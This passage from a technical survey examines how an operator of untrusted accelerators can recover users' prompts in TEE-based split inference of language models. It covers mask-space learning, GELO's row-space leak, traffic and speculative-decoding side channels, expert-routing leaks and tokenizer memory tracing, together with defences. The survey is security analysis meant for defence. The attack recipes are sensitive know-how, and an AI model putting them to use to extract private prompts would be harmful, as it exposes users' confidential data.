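Two simple defences didn't stop the attack. Combining a random subset of the base masks each time made the attacker need more samples, but the masks still lay in the same space. Using a larger base only made the attack take proportionally longer. Memory also limits the size of the base. For Llama 3 8B, a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 base masks per layer.

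Zhou and colleagues exploit the same weakness in masks added to weights. Several schemes hide a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin secret matrices. The TEE can correct for this product with little computation, but it changes W only within a small subspace. Their attack, Collapse, aligns several masked copies of the same weights, works out the added product, and corrects the remaining error by fine-tuning on a small amount of data.

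### What this means for prompts

None of these attacks on secret bases recovers a prompt. The attack on TransLinkGuard also requires the device's owner to feed the TEE made-up inputs, which an honest operator in split inference would not do. But an attacker can learn a secret mask space from samples, and this also applies to masks that protect prompts.

An honest operator could collect those samples from ordinary traffic. Chat services usually put the same opening tokens, often including a system prompt, before every conversation. The hidden states of these tokens are the same each time, at every layer, because they don't depend on later tokens. An operator who knows the opening can compute these states and subtract them from the masked rows, leaving only the masks.

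With ten base masks, the operator could normally recover the whole mask space from one conversation that began with ten known tokens. With 2,048, the operator would need about 70 conversations that each began with 30 known tokens. The operator could then build N and read every other row along the directions the masks don't cover, as with Talaria's public base. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on prompts, but it uses the same linear algebra as the attack on TransLinkGuard.

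As a remedy, *Precomputed Noise* suggests that a trusted server could send the TEE batches of single-use masks and their corrections. This would remove the shared space, but the TEE would depend on a network connection, and the trusted server would have to do a full multiplication for every mask.

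## Mixing the tokens of a batch with a secret matrix

The TEE can undo a mixing matrix without knowing anything about the weights, whereas removing an additive mask requires a correction that depends on them. Belikov and Fedotov built GELO on this advantage. Mixing hides the individual rows of H but doesn't change the space they span, and an operator who knows the weights can probably use that space to recover the prompt.

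### How GELO works

For each batch, the TEE stacks n token rows into H, draws a fresh random invertible matrix A with n rows and n columns, and sends U = AH. Every row of U is a weighted sum of all the rows of H. The accelerator returns Y = UW, and the TEE computes

A⁻¹Y = A⁻¹(AH)W = (A⁻¹A)HW = HW.

This holds for any H, any W and any invertible A, because matrix multiplication is associative. A combines the rows of H and W combines its columns, so they can be applied in either order.

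Because of rounding, the result is only approximately the same. Belikov and Fedotov ran Llama 2 7B with and without GELO on 1,000 text samples and compared the most likely next token at each position. The predictions always matched at 32-bit precision, and matched 99.8% of the time in float16 and 98.8% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits. At 98.8% agreement per token, most 200-token responses would differ somewhere from the unprotected model's, though they would not necessarily be worse.

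Before GELO, *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2020) mixed K images with one row of random noise, sent all K + 1 mixtures to a GPU, and inverted the mixing when the results came back. It also drew a new matrix for each batch. GELO applies this method to the tokens of a language model. Its TEE mixes several users' requests, watches for repeated tokens, and adds random tokens if someone seems to be flooding the batch with known ones. The TEE also computes the first few layers and the last layer itself.

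The scheme needs several rows to mix. With one row, A is a single number, and U is the hidden state multiplied by that number. The operator can rescale U to the usual length and match it against candidates. During decoding, each conversation contributes only one row, so a user who is alone on the server gets almost no protection unless the TEE adds other rows.

### What orthogonal mixing reveals

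GELO's default is an orthogonal A, meaning that AᵀA is the identity matrix. The inverse is then simply Aᵀ, and unmixing doesn't amplify rounding errors. But orthogonality also lets the operator cancel A:

UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH.

HᵀH, which Belikov and Fedotov call the covariance, is a d × d matrix that records how the columns of H vary together. For example, an orthogonal A might turn two tokens with rows (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 3, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 1, 0)/√2. The squares in the third column add up to 5 both before mixing (4 + 1) and after it (4.5 + 0.5). Every other entry of HᵀH also stays the same.

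The operator also learns the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, because UUᵀ = AHHᵀAᵀ has the same ones. These eigenvalues describe how similar the tokens are to one another overall. Neither UᵀU nor UUᵀ gives H directly, but an operator who can guess everything in a batch can confirm the guess by computing HᵀH and comparing it with UᵀU.

A general invertible A prevents this calculation, because UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH and the operator doesn't know AᵀA. The TEE then has to invert A for each batch, which takes on the order of n³ steps. It also has to avoid matrices that stretch some directions far more than others, since inverting them magnifies rounding errors. Belikov and Fedotov suggest keeping the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, below 100. A ratio closer to 1 makes the computation more stable but also brings UᵀU closer to a multiple of the covariance.

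The other remedy keeps A orthogonal and adds k secret random rows S, called shields, to the batch before mixing. The operator then sees

UᵀU = HᵀH + SᵀS.

Belikov and Fedotov recommend that shields make up about 5% of the rows and be 4 to 10 times as long as an average hidden state. In a batch of 512 rows, 26 shields at ten times the usual length account for about 84% of the total squared length.

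They argue that the operator can't separate the two terms because S is secret and new each time. This claim seems too strong. SᵀS affects only 26 of the 4,096 dimensions, and shields this long should stand out as the strongest directions in UᵀU. An operator could estimate those directions, discard them, and read nearly all of the covariance in the remaining dimensions, much as with additive masks from a small base. Shields that resemble real hidden states would be harder to find.

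### Source-separation attacks

Recovering H from U without knowing A is an instance of blind source separation. The classic example is separating the voices at a party using recordings from several microphones. The best-known method, independent component analysis (ICA), relies on the fact that sums of independent signals are closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves. It searches for combinations of the recordings that are as far from normal as possible.

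Belikov and Fedotov tried ICA and two related algorithms on batches of 64 to 1,024 rows. They paired each recovered row with a true one and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. Without shields, or with shields of ordinary length, ICA reached median similarities of 0.42 to 0.53. With ordinary-length shields and at least 256 rows, it recovered about one row in twenty almost exactly, as the 95th percentile of similarity was 0.97 to 0.99.

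Shields ten times as long reduced the 95th percentile to below 0.28, and to 0.13 in some larger batches. This is good evidence that they protect against standard source separation. But the attacks didn't first try to find and remove the shields, so the results don't show how well shields work against an operator who expects them.

ICA also works best with many samples of the same mixture, which the operator can't collect if A changes each time. A version that combined ten batches reached a similarity of only about 0.2. Belikov and Fedotov argue more generally that if the matrices and the hidden states are independent from batch to batch, other batches add no information about this one. But the same prompt passes through the accelerator at every offloaded layer, each time with a new A, and its hidden states at those layers are not independent, because the prompt determines all of them.

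### Attacks with known tokens

An operator often knows some of the rows in a batch, perhaps because they belong to a standard opening or to the operator's own requests. Belikov and Fedotov call these known rows anchors. Their attacks estimate how A mixed the anchors into U, remove that contribution and run source separation on what remains.

Knowing more tokens mostly made the attacks less effective. In one version, the 95th-percentile similarity for the unknown rows fell from 0.34 with no anchors to 0.21 with 100, and rose to 0.41 only when more than 90% of the rows were known. Belikov and Fedotov also measured the attacks' error in recovering the dot products between unknown tokens, where 0 is perfect and guessing zero for every product gives 1. Without shields, a few anchors reduced the error from 1.41 to about 0.8. With shields at ten times the usual length, the error started at 65 and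 fell below 1 only when most of the batch was known.

The first result more likely reflects a weakness of the attack than a strength of GELO, because an attacker who knows 100 tokens can always ignore them and do as well as one who knows none. Belikov and Fedotov, however, call the result a key strength of GELO.

The likely cause is that the attack estimates A by regressing U on the known rows. This is accurate only if the unknown rows are uncorrelated with the known ones, and hidden states are strongly correlated. The operator can instead solve cU = h exactly, where h is a known row. If the rows of U are linearly independent, the only solution c is the corresponding row of A⁻¹. If A is orthogonal, c is also the corresponding column of A, so the operator can subtract the known token's contribution from U without error. Each subtraction leaves a smaller mixing problem. If the operator knows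 every row but one, including the shields, it can recover the last row exactly, apart from its sign.

Known tokens are common. In 10 million hidden states from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, 16.4% were exact duplicates, nearly all of them markers for the beginning or end of a text. Without those markers, the figure was 0.15%. Duplicates also lower the rank of U, the number of linearly independent rows, which the operator can learn because mixing doesn't change it. If eight prompts in a batch start with the same 20 tokens, 140 rows are repeats, and the rank is 140 lower than the number of rows. Caching common openings, as Belikov and Fedotov suggest, would avoid this.

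### Learned attacks

Belikov and Fedotov also trained neural networks on mixed batches. One network had to pick out, from a list of candidates, the texts that had contributed to a batch. The table shows the share of probability it assigned to the right texts in held-out tests. Guessing would give 0.0625. "Manifold" shields imitate the distribution of real hidden states.

| Shield rows | Length relative to hidden states | Llama 2 | Qwen |
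|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 5% | 1× | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian, 5% | 5× | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian, 5% | 10× | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Manifold, 5% | 10× | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Manifold, 1–14% | 5–30×, varying | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Gaussian shields of the recommended lengths therefore still leave detection at six to eleven times chance. The last row is the most puzzling because the same defence looks nearly perfect on Llama and poor on Qwen. Nothing in the method depends on the model, so the attack on Llama may have failed to train well.

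Another network, described earlier, tried to recover the individual hidden states. Its score is the probability it assigned to the right ones, which would be about 0.065 by chance. Without shields, the result depended mainly on how many texts shared the batch:

| Texts in the batch | Tokens from each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.44 |
| 4–8 | 32–64 | 0.22 |
| 8–16 | 16–32 | 0.15 |
| 16–32 | 8–16 | 0.11 |
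| 32–64 | 4–8 | 0.07 |

Tokens from the same text share a context, so their hidden states vary together, and the network can use this to group them. With many short texts there is little to group. Shields alone helped less. With four texts of 64 tokens and Gaussian shields at five times the usual length, the better training settings mentioned earlier still gave 0.41.

The safest setting in the table is closer to decoding on a busy server than to prefill, where a single prompt often has hundreds of tokens.

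### What mixing costs

Belikov and Fedotov measured GELO's overhead by passing random batches between two GPUs in one machine, both with GELO and undisguised. GELO took 29% longer with 64 rows, about 20% longer with 256 or 512, and 33% longer with 2,048. At 8,192 rows, generating A was so slow that the overhead reached 50%. The remote prototype described earlier, which ran a real model, had an overhead of 450%.

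The 20% figure understates GELO's computational overhead, because copying data took 81% of the time with mixing and 97% without it. At 512 rows, the trusted side spent 2.8 milliseconds generating A, mixing and unmixing to avoid a multiplication that took the other GPU 0.44 milliseconds. A trusted GPU of similar speed could have done the multiplication in a sixth of the time.

Sharing one mixture among the query, key and value projections would narrow the gap to about 3.3 milliseconds against 1.3. The TEE could also generate A in advance, since A doesn't depend on the prompt, which would leave about 1 millisecond. So GELO can save trusted computing time, but only a little at this batch size, and only if the transfers are fast.

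The added arithmetic also limits how many rows can be mixed together. For n rows of width d, mixing and unmixing one square projection takes 2n²d multiply-adds, and the projection itself takes nd². The ratio is 2n/d, or a quarter at n = 512 and d = 4,096. At the same width, mixing and unmixing 2,048 rows takes as much arithmetic as the projection.

### Why H looks hidden

The main argument for GELO's security is that U determines H only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix R, because (AR⁻¹)(RH) = AH = U. In the example with rows (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the operator couldn't rule out (1, 1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) from U alone, because a different A would turn those rows into the same U.

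Belikov and Fedotov say that H is ambiguous unless the operator has side information that ties R to the true tokens. But their threat model assumes that the operator knows the weights, and the weights provide such information.

The argument also shows that the row space of H, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, remains visible. All the matrices RH have this row space. Each row of U = AH is a weighted sum of rows of H, and each row of H = A⁻¹U is a weighted sum of rows of U, so U and H have the same row space. Belikov and Fedotov mention that rank, the dimension of this space, survives mixing, but they don't analyse the space itself.

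### The row-space test

An operator can compute a candidate token's hidden state and check whether it lies in the row space of U, which contains the hidden state of every token in the batch.

Suppose the TEE adds the shield (0, 0, 5, 5) to the two tokens in the example and mixes all three rows with a matrix that isn't orthogonal:

| Mixed row | How the TEE made it |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 9, 5) | first token + 2 × second token + shield |
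| (0, 1, 6, 5) | second token + shield |
| (1, 0, 7, 5) | first token + shield |

The operator sees only the left column. Solving a small set of linear equations gives a vector orthogonal to all three rows, v = (−2, −1, 1, −1). For the first mixed row, the product is −2 − 2 + 9 − 5 = 0, and the other two also give zero. The operator then tries two candidate tokens:

- (1, 0, 2, 0) gives −2 + 0 + 2 − 0 = 0, so it lies in the row space.
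- (1, 1, 1, 0) gives −2 − 1 + 1 − 0 = −2, so it can't be in the batch.

The operator has identified a true token without learning A, the other token or the shield. The shield enlarged the space, but the true rows are still in it. Making the shield longer wouldn't help, because its length doesn't affect which directions the space contains.

At full size, a batch of 512 rows leaves 3,584 dimensions orthogonal to everything in U. The operator computes an orthonormal basis for the row space once, then measures how far each candidate lies from it. To generate candidates by vocabulary matching, the operator starts with the marker that opens every prompt, tries each possible next token, keeps those whose states lie in the row space, and extends each of them. Several users in one batch produce several branches. For eight prompts of 64 tokens and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, the search takes at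 most about 16 million single-token trials.

As with plain hidden states, keeping the first few layers in the TEE doesn't prevent this. Each offloaded layer also provides a new row space that the same prompt has to fit, so a wrong token that passes at one layer can fail at another.

If A is orthogonal, the operator can also check the length of the coefficient vector. To build a row that occurs once in H from the rows of U, the operator needs coefficients that form a column of A, and every column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. In the example, (1, 1, 3, 0) passes the row-space test because it is the sum of two tokens in the batch, although it is not in the batch itself. Its coefficients are the sum of two columns of A, so they have length √2. This check also works with shields, because they are additional rows of the mixed matrix.

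### When the test works

The row-space test is a deduction from GELO's equations. Nobody appears to have tried it on GELO, and it depends on three conditions.

The test can rule out candidates only if the batch has fewer independent rows than the hidden states have dimensions. With 4,096 independent rows, the row space of Llama 2 7B's hidden states would be the whole space, and every candidate would pass. GELO's most efficient batches have 256 to 512 rows, far below this limit.

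The numbers also have to be precise enough, because rounding moves the true rows slightly out of the observed space and the operator has to accept small distances. But the TEE recovers each row's product from the returned data with the same coefficients that the operator needs to rebuild that row from U, so an error in U large enough to hide a true row would tend to damage the model's output too. Even in bfloat16, where rounding changes each number by at most about 0.4%, an orthogonal A should leave true rows very close to the observed space.

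Finally, wrong candidates must not be close to weighted sums of the true rows. This is the most uncertain condition, because hidden states don't fill their space evenly. Belikov and Fedotov measured a participation ratio of 123 for 3.5 million states from Llama 2 7B. The ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions, and it would be 4,096 if the states varied equally in all directions. If the states lay entirely within 123 dimensions, a batch with 123 independent rows would span them all and the test would be useless.

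Even when the ratio is low, the remaining dimensions can still contain variance. If the variances declined as a power of their rank, for example, a ratio of 123 would leave about a third of the variance outside the best-fitting 512 dimensions, and wrong candidates would be easy to tell apart from true ones. The actual decline could be steeper, and measuring it would largely settle whether wrong candidates are that easy to identify.

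### The same test on training data

The closest experimental evidence comes from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send a server only gradients, the suggested changes to the weights. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that recovers the training text from these gradients. For the query projection Q = XW, the gradient is XᵀD, where D contains the derivative of the training loss with respect to each entry of Q. Each column of XᵀD is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of X. The coefficients come from D, which the server doesn't know, so D corresponds to GELO's secret matrix.

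The DAGER attack tests whether each candidate lies in the space spanned by the gradient's columns. It begins with the first layer, where each row depends only on the token and sometimes its position, then uses the second layer to order the tokens. In one test on GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the batch held 32 texts totaling 391 tokens. The first-layer check reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300. Adding the second layer left exactly the 32 correct ones.

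On Llama-2-7B, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 short texts with word-overlap scores of at least 97.9 out of 100. It failed when the number of tokens approached or exceeded the number of dimensions. For film reviews on GPT-2, the score fell from 98 with 32 texts to 3 with 64. These results suggest that real hidden states are usually distinct enough for the test to work when a batch has far fewer tokens than dimensions. They don't cover shields or the deeper layers that GELO would expose.

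Low precision is a problem for a strict threshold rather than for the idea itself. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) repeated the DAGER attack on Gemma-3-4B with gradients stored in bfloat16, and it recovered nothing. Their own attack adjusts the candidate to minimize the sum of its distances from the space over 15 layers, and its score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. With slight random noise on the gradients of a single 16-token text, DAGER again scored zero and TIGER scored 97.4. With a hundred times as much noise, TIGER still scored 71.

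An operator attacking GELO could combine layers in the same way. The operator would also have an easier starting point because A is invertible by design, while the attacks on gradients have to assume that D has full rank.

### What would block the test

The most direct defence is a larger batch. The TEE could mix at least 4,096 independent rows, using real tokens or shields, so that no direction stays free. But at n = d, mixing and unmixing take twice as much arithmetic as the projection they protect, not counting the work of generating A. A trusted GPU would do less work by multiplying by W itself. Using slightly fewer than 4,096 rows wouldn't be reliable either, because one free direction at each of 25 layers would still give the operator 25 equations that a candidate must satisfy.

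The TEE could instead add a little noise to every hidden state before mixing and not remove it afterwards. This would move the true rows out of the space in every direction, which shields don't do. It would also change the model's output, and TIGER's results suggest that small amounts of noise stop only attacks that use a strict threshold. Noise strong enough to hide the rows would need its own correction, so the TEE would again have to compute additive masks.

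A third defence is to keep the mixed rows apart. The first version of DarKnight sent all its mixtures to one GPU, and Hashemi and colleagues calculated that at most one bit would leak from a one-megapixel image. That bound can't hold against an operator who sees every mixture and has a list of a thousand candidate images, because the operator could use the row-space test to pick out the right one. The second version, *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021), gives each GPU only one mixed row and offers no provable privacy if all the GPUs pool their data. One row that includes fresh random noise can hide the inputs, but an operator who controls every accelerator outside the TEE can combine the rows and run the test.

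## What remains visible when every tensor is hidden

If the TEE hides every row with a fresh, uniformly random mask, the operator learns nothing from the numbers it receives. It still sees how many rows arrive, when they arrive and which weights it applies to them. These facts can reveal the topic of the text and sometimes the text itself.

### Permitted leakage

Security definitions usually list such facts as permitted leakage. Huang and colleagues' definition for Talaria compares only prompts with the same public metadata, so a system can fully satisfy it even if the operator can work out a prompt from its length.

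A clinic's form might have fifty possible diagnoses. The operator can count the tokens in each version of the form, and "flu" makes a shorter prompt than "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". If only one diagnosis gives a prompt of 212 tokens, the operator can identify it from the prompt's length.

| What the operator sees | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Rows sent during prefill | length of the prompt in tokens |
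| Number of decoding steps | length of the response |
| Changes in the number of rows per step | when requests join and leave a batch |
| Gaps between transfers | pauses, tool use, time the user spends reading |
| Weight matrices used | the model, the layer and any custom add-on weights |

*OTRO* measures how much a prompt's length can reveal. An operator who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 taken from real chatbot conversations needs 14.29 bits to identify it. The prompt's length in bytes supplies 8.75 of those bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among 47 equally likely prompts, or roughly two for prompts over 500 bytes. This is close to a worst case because real operators have no such list, and a token count is less precise than a byte count. But a cloud operator also carries the user's encrypted request to the TEE, and ordinary encryption doesn't hide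 the request's size.

The length of a response can also reveal information about its content. According to *Spill The Beans* (2025), earlier researchers used response times to estimate the number of output tokens, then used that estimate to infer the target language of a translation or the label a classifier had chosen.

The TEE can hide prompt and response lengths by adding dummy rows. Rounding a 300-token prompt up to 512 rows adds 71% to the weight arithmetic. To hide a response's length, the TEE can deliver the text as soon as it is finished and keep sending dummy rows to the accelerator. This avoids delaying the user but makes the accelerator do useless work.

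### Topics and text from encrypted traffic

Most experiments on lengths and timing concern an eavesdropper on the network. They matter here because the response leaves the TEE through the operator's network. Chatbots usually send each token as soon as it is ready, so the size of each encrypted packet shows roughly how many characters the token contains.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such traffic reveals the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets. On their metric, a perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Most of the signal came from packet sizes. For Mistral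 Large, classifiers scored 100% using sizes alone and at most 64% using timing alone.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on that topic. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the data can't establish it. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, only about 7% of the conversations it flagged would be about money laundering.

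*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the conversation itself. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. Given a victim's traffic, the attacker retrieves the most similar recordings, has a language model write a response that fits the observed lengths, has a second model guess the prompt, and then repeats the process with the improved guess. On medical and legal applications, *NetEcho* reports recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation, despite the defences in place. That figure combines similarity in characters, phrases and meaning, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the words were right. Conversations within one specialised application also tend to resemble each other, which helps the attacker.

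Speculative decoding adds another signal. To save time, a small model or a lookup table proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together. Predictable text passes in long runs and surprising text one token at a time, so the number of tokens produced at each step depends on what the text is. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked:

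| Speculation method | Accuracy, low randomness | Accuracy, high randomness |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

When the attacker had only similar questions to train on, accuracy in identifying the disease or symptom fell to between 20% and 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. In split inference, the operator can look for the same pattern in the outgoing packets, and in the number of rows per step if the number of proposed tokens varies.

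Partial defences add little overhead but leave much of the signal. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, random padding, sending five tokens at a time and adding fake packets each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points on the models they chose as hard to protect. Wei and colleagues almost eliminated their attack by padding every packet to a fixed size, but this made the payload 230 times larger. A TEE that sent the whole response at once would leak only its total length and the time it took, but users couldn't start reading until the response was complete.

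### Shared caches

Many services keep the KV cache of text that several users send, such as a system prompt, to avoid processing it again. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary customer can exploit this. The attacker sends a guess at someone else's prompt, and an unusually fast reply shows that the cache already contains that text. The attacker then extends successful guesses to reconstruct the prompt gradually.

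An operator who runs the accelerator could detect a cached prefix without measuring delays, by sending a 300-token guess as a customer and counting the rows that reach the accelerator. If only 44 arrive, the TEE had already cached the first 256 tokens.

Keeping each user's cache separate stops this attack, but Wu and colleagues found that without sharing, the wait for the first token can be up to 14 times longer for a 10,000-token prompt. Their own system shares only the parts of a prompt that a detector classifies as harmless, so any secret the detector misses remains exposed. This system cut the wait by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing.

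### Which experts the model uses

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The experts contain most of the weights, so a designer would want to run them on the accelerator. But even if the TEE runs the router and masks every row perfectly, it has to specify which expert's weights the accelerator applies, so the operator sees the router's choices.

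Those expert choices can be enough to recover most of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model that routes each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They recorded the choices for 100 million tokens of web text and trained a transformer to reconstruct the text from them. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler network that processed each token's expert choices separately recovered 63.1%.

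The choice of experts in a single layer can reveal most of the information needed to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so the choice can supply up to about 15 bits, and identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes fewer than 18.

Nuriyev and Kulp haven't measured how well the attack works on long texts or when the attacker sees only some layers. But an operator with the weights shouldn't be limited to short passages, because it can use vocabulary matching, comparing expert choices instead of hidden states. Rounding might occasionally change a close routing decision, but with 24 layers to compare, the operator can tolerate a few mismatches.

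During prefill, the TEE can hide the link between tokens and experts by shuffling the rows for each expert and masking every copy separately. The operator then sees only how many rows each expert receives. In *CipherGenome*, Yang and Liu (2026) tested what an operator could learn from these counts in a genome model with 15.1 billion parameters. Their system keeps attention and the router on a trusted client and sends encrypted rows to experts on untrusted GPUs.

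An attack that recovered 99.8% of first-layer tokens from unencrypted rows did no better on encrypted rows than always guessing the most common token. But the size of each expert's batch was enough to identify a sequence's source among 16 groups of organisms with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. Padding every expert's batch to the size of the largest one in that layer reduced this accuracy to 8.9% and made inference 20% slower.

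Padding adds much more overhead during decoding. If a single conversation is running, each layer processes one token, and hiding the router's choice means sending a row to every expert. For gpt-oss-20b, that means using 32 experts instead of 4, which is eight times the expert arithmetic. Large batches reduce the waste, but only if enough users are active at the same time.

### Watching the TEE from outside

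Even if the accelerator leaked nothing, the operator could still observe the trusted side. The host software can't read the TEE's memory, but it manages that memory and shares processor caches with the TEE, so it can find out which addresses the TEE uses. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a tool that runs entirely in software on the host and traces these accesses on Intel TDX in blocks as small as 64 bytes.

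The tokenizer is especially exposed because it works on the raw text through table lookups. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which splits each word into characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to a table of permitted merges. For "cat", a tokenizer might make these lookups:

1. It looks up "c", "a" and "t" in the vocabulary.
2. It looks up the pairs "c" + "a" and "a" + "t" in the merge table.
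3. It joins "a" and "t", then looks up "c" + "at".

The operator sees only the addresses the tokenizer accesses, but the tokenizer's tables are public and stay in the same place while the server runs. Once the operator has worked out which address belongs to which entry, it can read the characters from the tokenizer's first step and the merges from the later ones. *OTRO* reports that TDXRay reconstructed prompts with more than 90% similarity to the originals. Masks and confidential GPUs can't prevent this, because the tokenizer finishes before the first matrix multiplication.

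The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which moves and re-encrypts data so that the sequence of addresses doesn't depend on which entries a program reads. A conventional version made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and the wait for the first token 3.1 times longer on average. *OTRO* reduces these delays. Because tokenizer tables never change, it can keep many copies, each in a different secret order, and reshuffle used copies in the background. It also tokenizes the next part of a prompt while the GPU processes the previous one.

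With three of the four models tested, this added no delay for 100,000-word prompts but roughly doubled the wait for 2,000-word prompts, to about a quarter of a second. The fourth model, Gemma-3-4B, processed prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up, and the wait stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. The copies also take 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

*OTRO* also has to hide the number of lookups. Without padding, the count and the byte length together narrowed the list of 20,000 prompts to about three candidates. Dummy lookups made the count nearly useless for narrowing the list, but the byte length remained visible.

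Protecting the tokenizer doesn't protect the embedding lookups that follow. *I Know What You Said* (2025) shows that these lookups can leak both input and output text through the processor's cache. In split inference, the TEE itself looks up the embedding for every token of the prompt and the response.

Optimisations inside the TEE can create similar leaks. In some models, most entries in the feed-forward block are zero for any given token, and fast software skips the corresponding weights. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model running this way inside an Intel TDX machine. The attack monitored whether the software read the weights for 100 selected entries in the first layer, which gave one bit per entry for each token. It then tried likely tokens on its own copy of the model until the pattern matched. The recovered prompts and responses scored above 0.95 out of 1 for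 word overlap, and the monitoring slowed inference by only 3.7% to 7.2%. Reading every weight regardless of the token would close this leak but lose the speed gain.

### When the operator deviates

So far the operator has done all the multiplications correctly. An operator willing to interfere can learn more, sometimes without returning a wrong number.

The operator can, for example, submit its own prompts. These provide known tokens for attacks on mixed batches and also let it isolate a victim's metadata. If the operator's requests make up the rest of a batch, it can compute their expert counts on its own copy of the model and subtract them from the totals to get the victim's counts.

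Replaying a request helps the operator if each run leaks a little. With SpliTEE's noise at ε = 1, 225 runs of the same prompt would give the operator as much information as one run at ε = 15, which by the earlier estimate is too little noise to protect the prompt. Uniform one-time masks avoid this problem if the TEE draws new ones for each run. A secure connection should reject a repeated message, but the TEE must also ensure that a restart or a restored old file can't bring back used masks.

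By returning wrong products, the operator can learn about scores it can't read. Suppose the accelerator computes the scores for the next token and the operator adds 10 to the score of the end-of-response marker. The TEE removes its mask but not the added 10. If the TEE always picks the highest score, the response ends as soon as the marker's true score comes within 10 of the best one. The operator can see when decoding stops, so by repeating this with different amounts, it could learn how close the model was to stopping at each step. Nobody appears to have tested this attack. SpliTEE would be vulnerable because it sends this multiplication to the accelerator and doesn't check the result.

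### Freivalds' check

Slalom does check its products, using what Batan Arachchige and colleagues identify as Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE chooses a secret random column c and computes Wc in advance. When the accelerator returns y as the product of x and W, the TEE tests whether

yc = x(Wc).

If y = xW, both sides are equal. If the operator has added an error e, they differ by ec, which is rarely zero when the operator doesn't know c.

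In an example modulo 101, x = (5, 1) and the rows of W are (7, 2) and (3, 5), so the correct product xW is (38, 15). If c has entries 4 and 9, Wc has entries 46 and 57. The TEE computes x(Wc) = 5 × 46 + 1 × 57 = 287, which leaves a remainder of 85.

| Returned product | Calculation | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (38, 15), correct | 38 × 4 + 15 × 9 = 287 | 85 | passes |
| (38, 16), wrong | 38 × 4 + 16 × 9 = 296 | 94 | fails |
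| (47, 11), wrong | 47 × 4 + 11 × 9 = 287 | 85 | passes |

The last product passes because its error, (9, −4), happens to cancel when multiplied by c. An operator who doesn't know c has a 1 in 101 chance of choosing such an error. With a 31-bit prime, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion, and adding a second secret column squares that chance.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the check takes 8,192 multiply-adds per row, compared with 16.8 million to recompute the product. The TEE can apply it directly to the masked row, so it works with any cover. It also detects when the operator returns an old product for a newly masked row or computes a product with altered weights. Whether a wrong product passes depends on e and c but not on the prompt, so the operator learns nothing about the prompt from a failed check.

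The check requires the TEE to have the true weights when it computes Wc. A TEE without them, as in Talaria, would have to get Wc from the operator, which would reveal c. Even an honest operator's results contain small floating-point errors, so the TEE has to accept a margin of error, and the operator can hide a deviation within it.

Checks of this kind cannot detect copying. They also do not stop an operator from delaying a correct product to see whose response stalls, which would show which user's rows were in that batch.

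### How sealed the TEE is

All of this assumes that the operator can't see inside the TEE. Talaria's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, and SpliTEE's excludes side channels. Calling the operator honest doesn't justify these exclusions, because an honest operator can watch memory accesses or attach a probe and still return every product correctly.

Intel and AMD make similar exclusions. Hornetz and colleagues point out that Intel's threat model doesn't cover side channels in shared processor hardware. They found all three generations of Intel server processors they tested vulnerable. In *TDXRay* (2026), a security bulletin about that research, AMD classes the techniques as known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Whoever writes the inference software is therefore responsible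 for preventing leaks from the tokenizer. *SNPeek* (2025) introduces a toolkit for measuring such leaks on AMD machines, because developers had no systematic way to do so.

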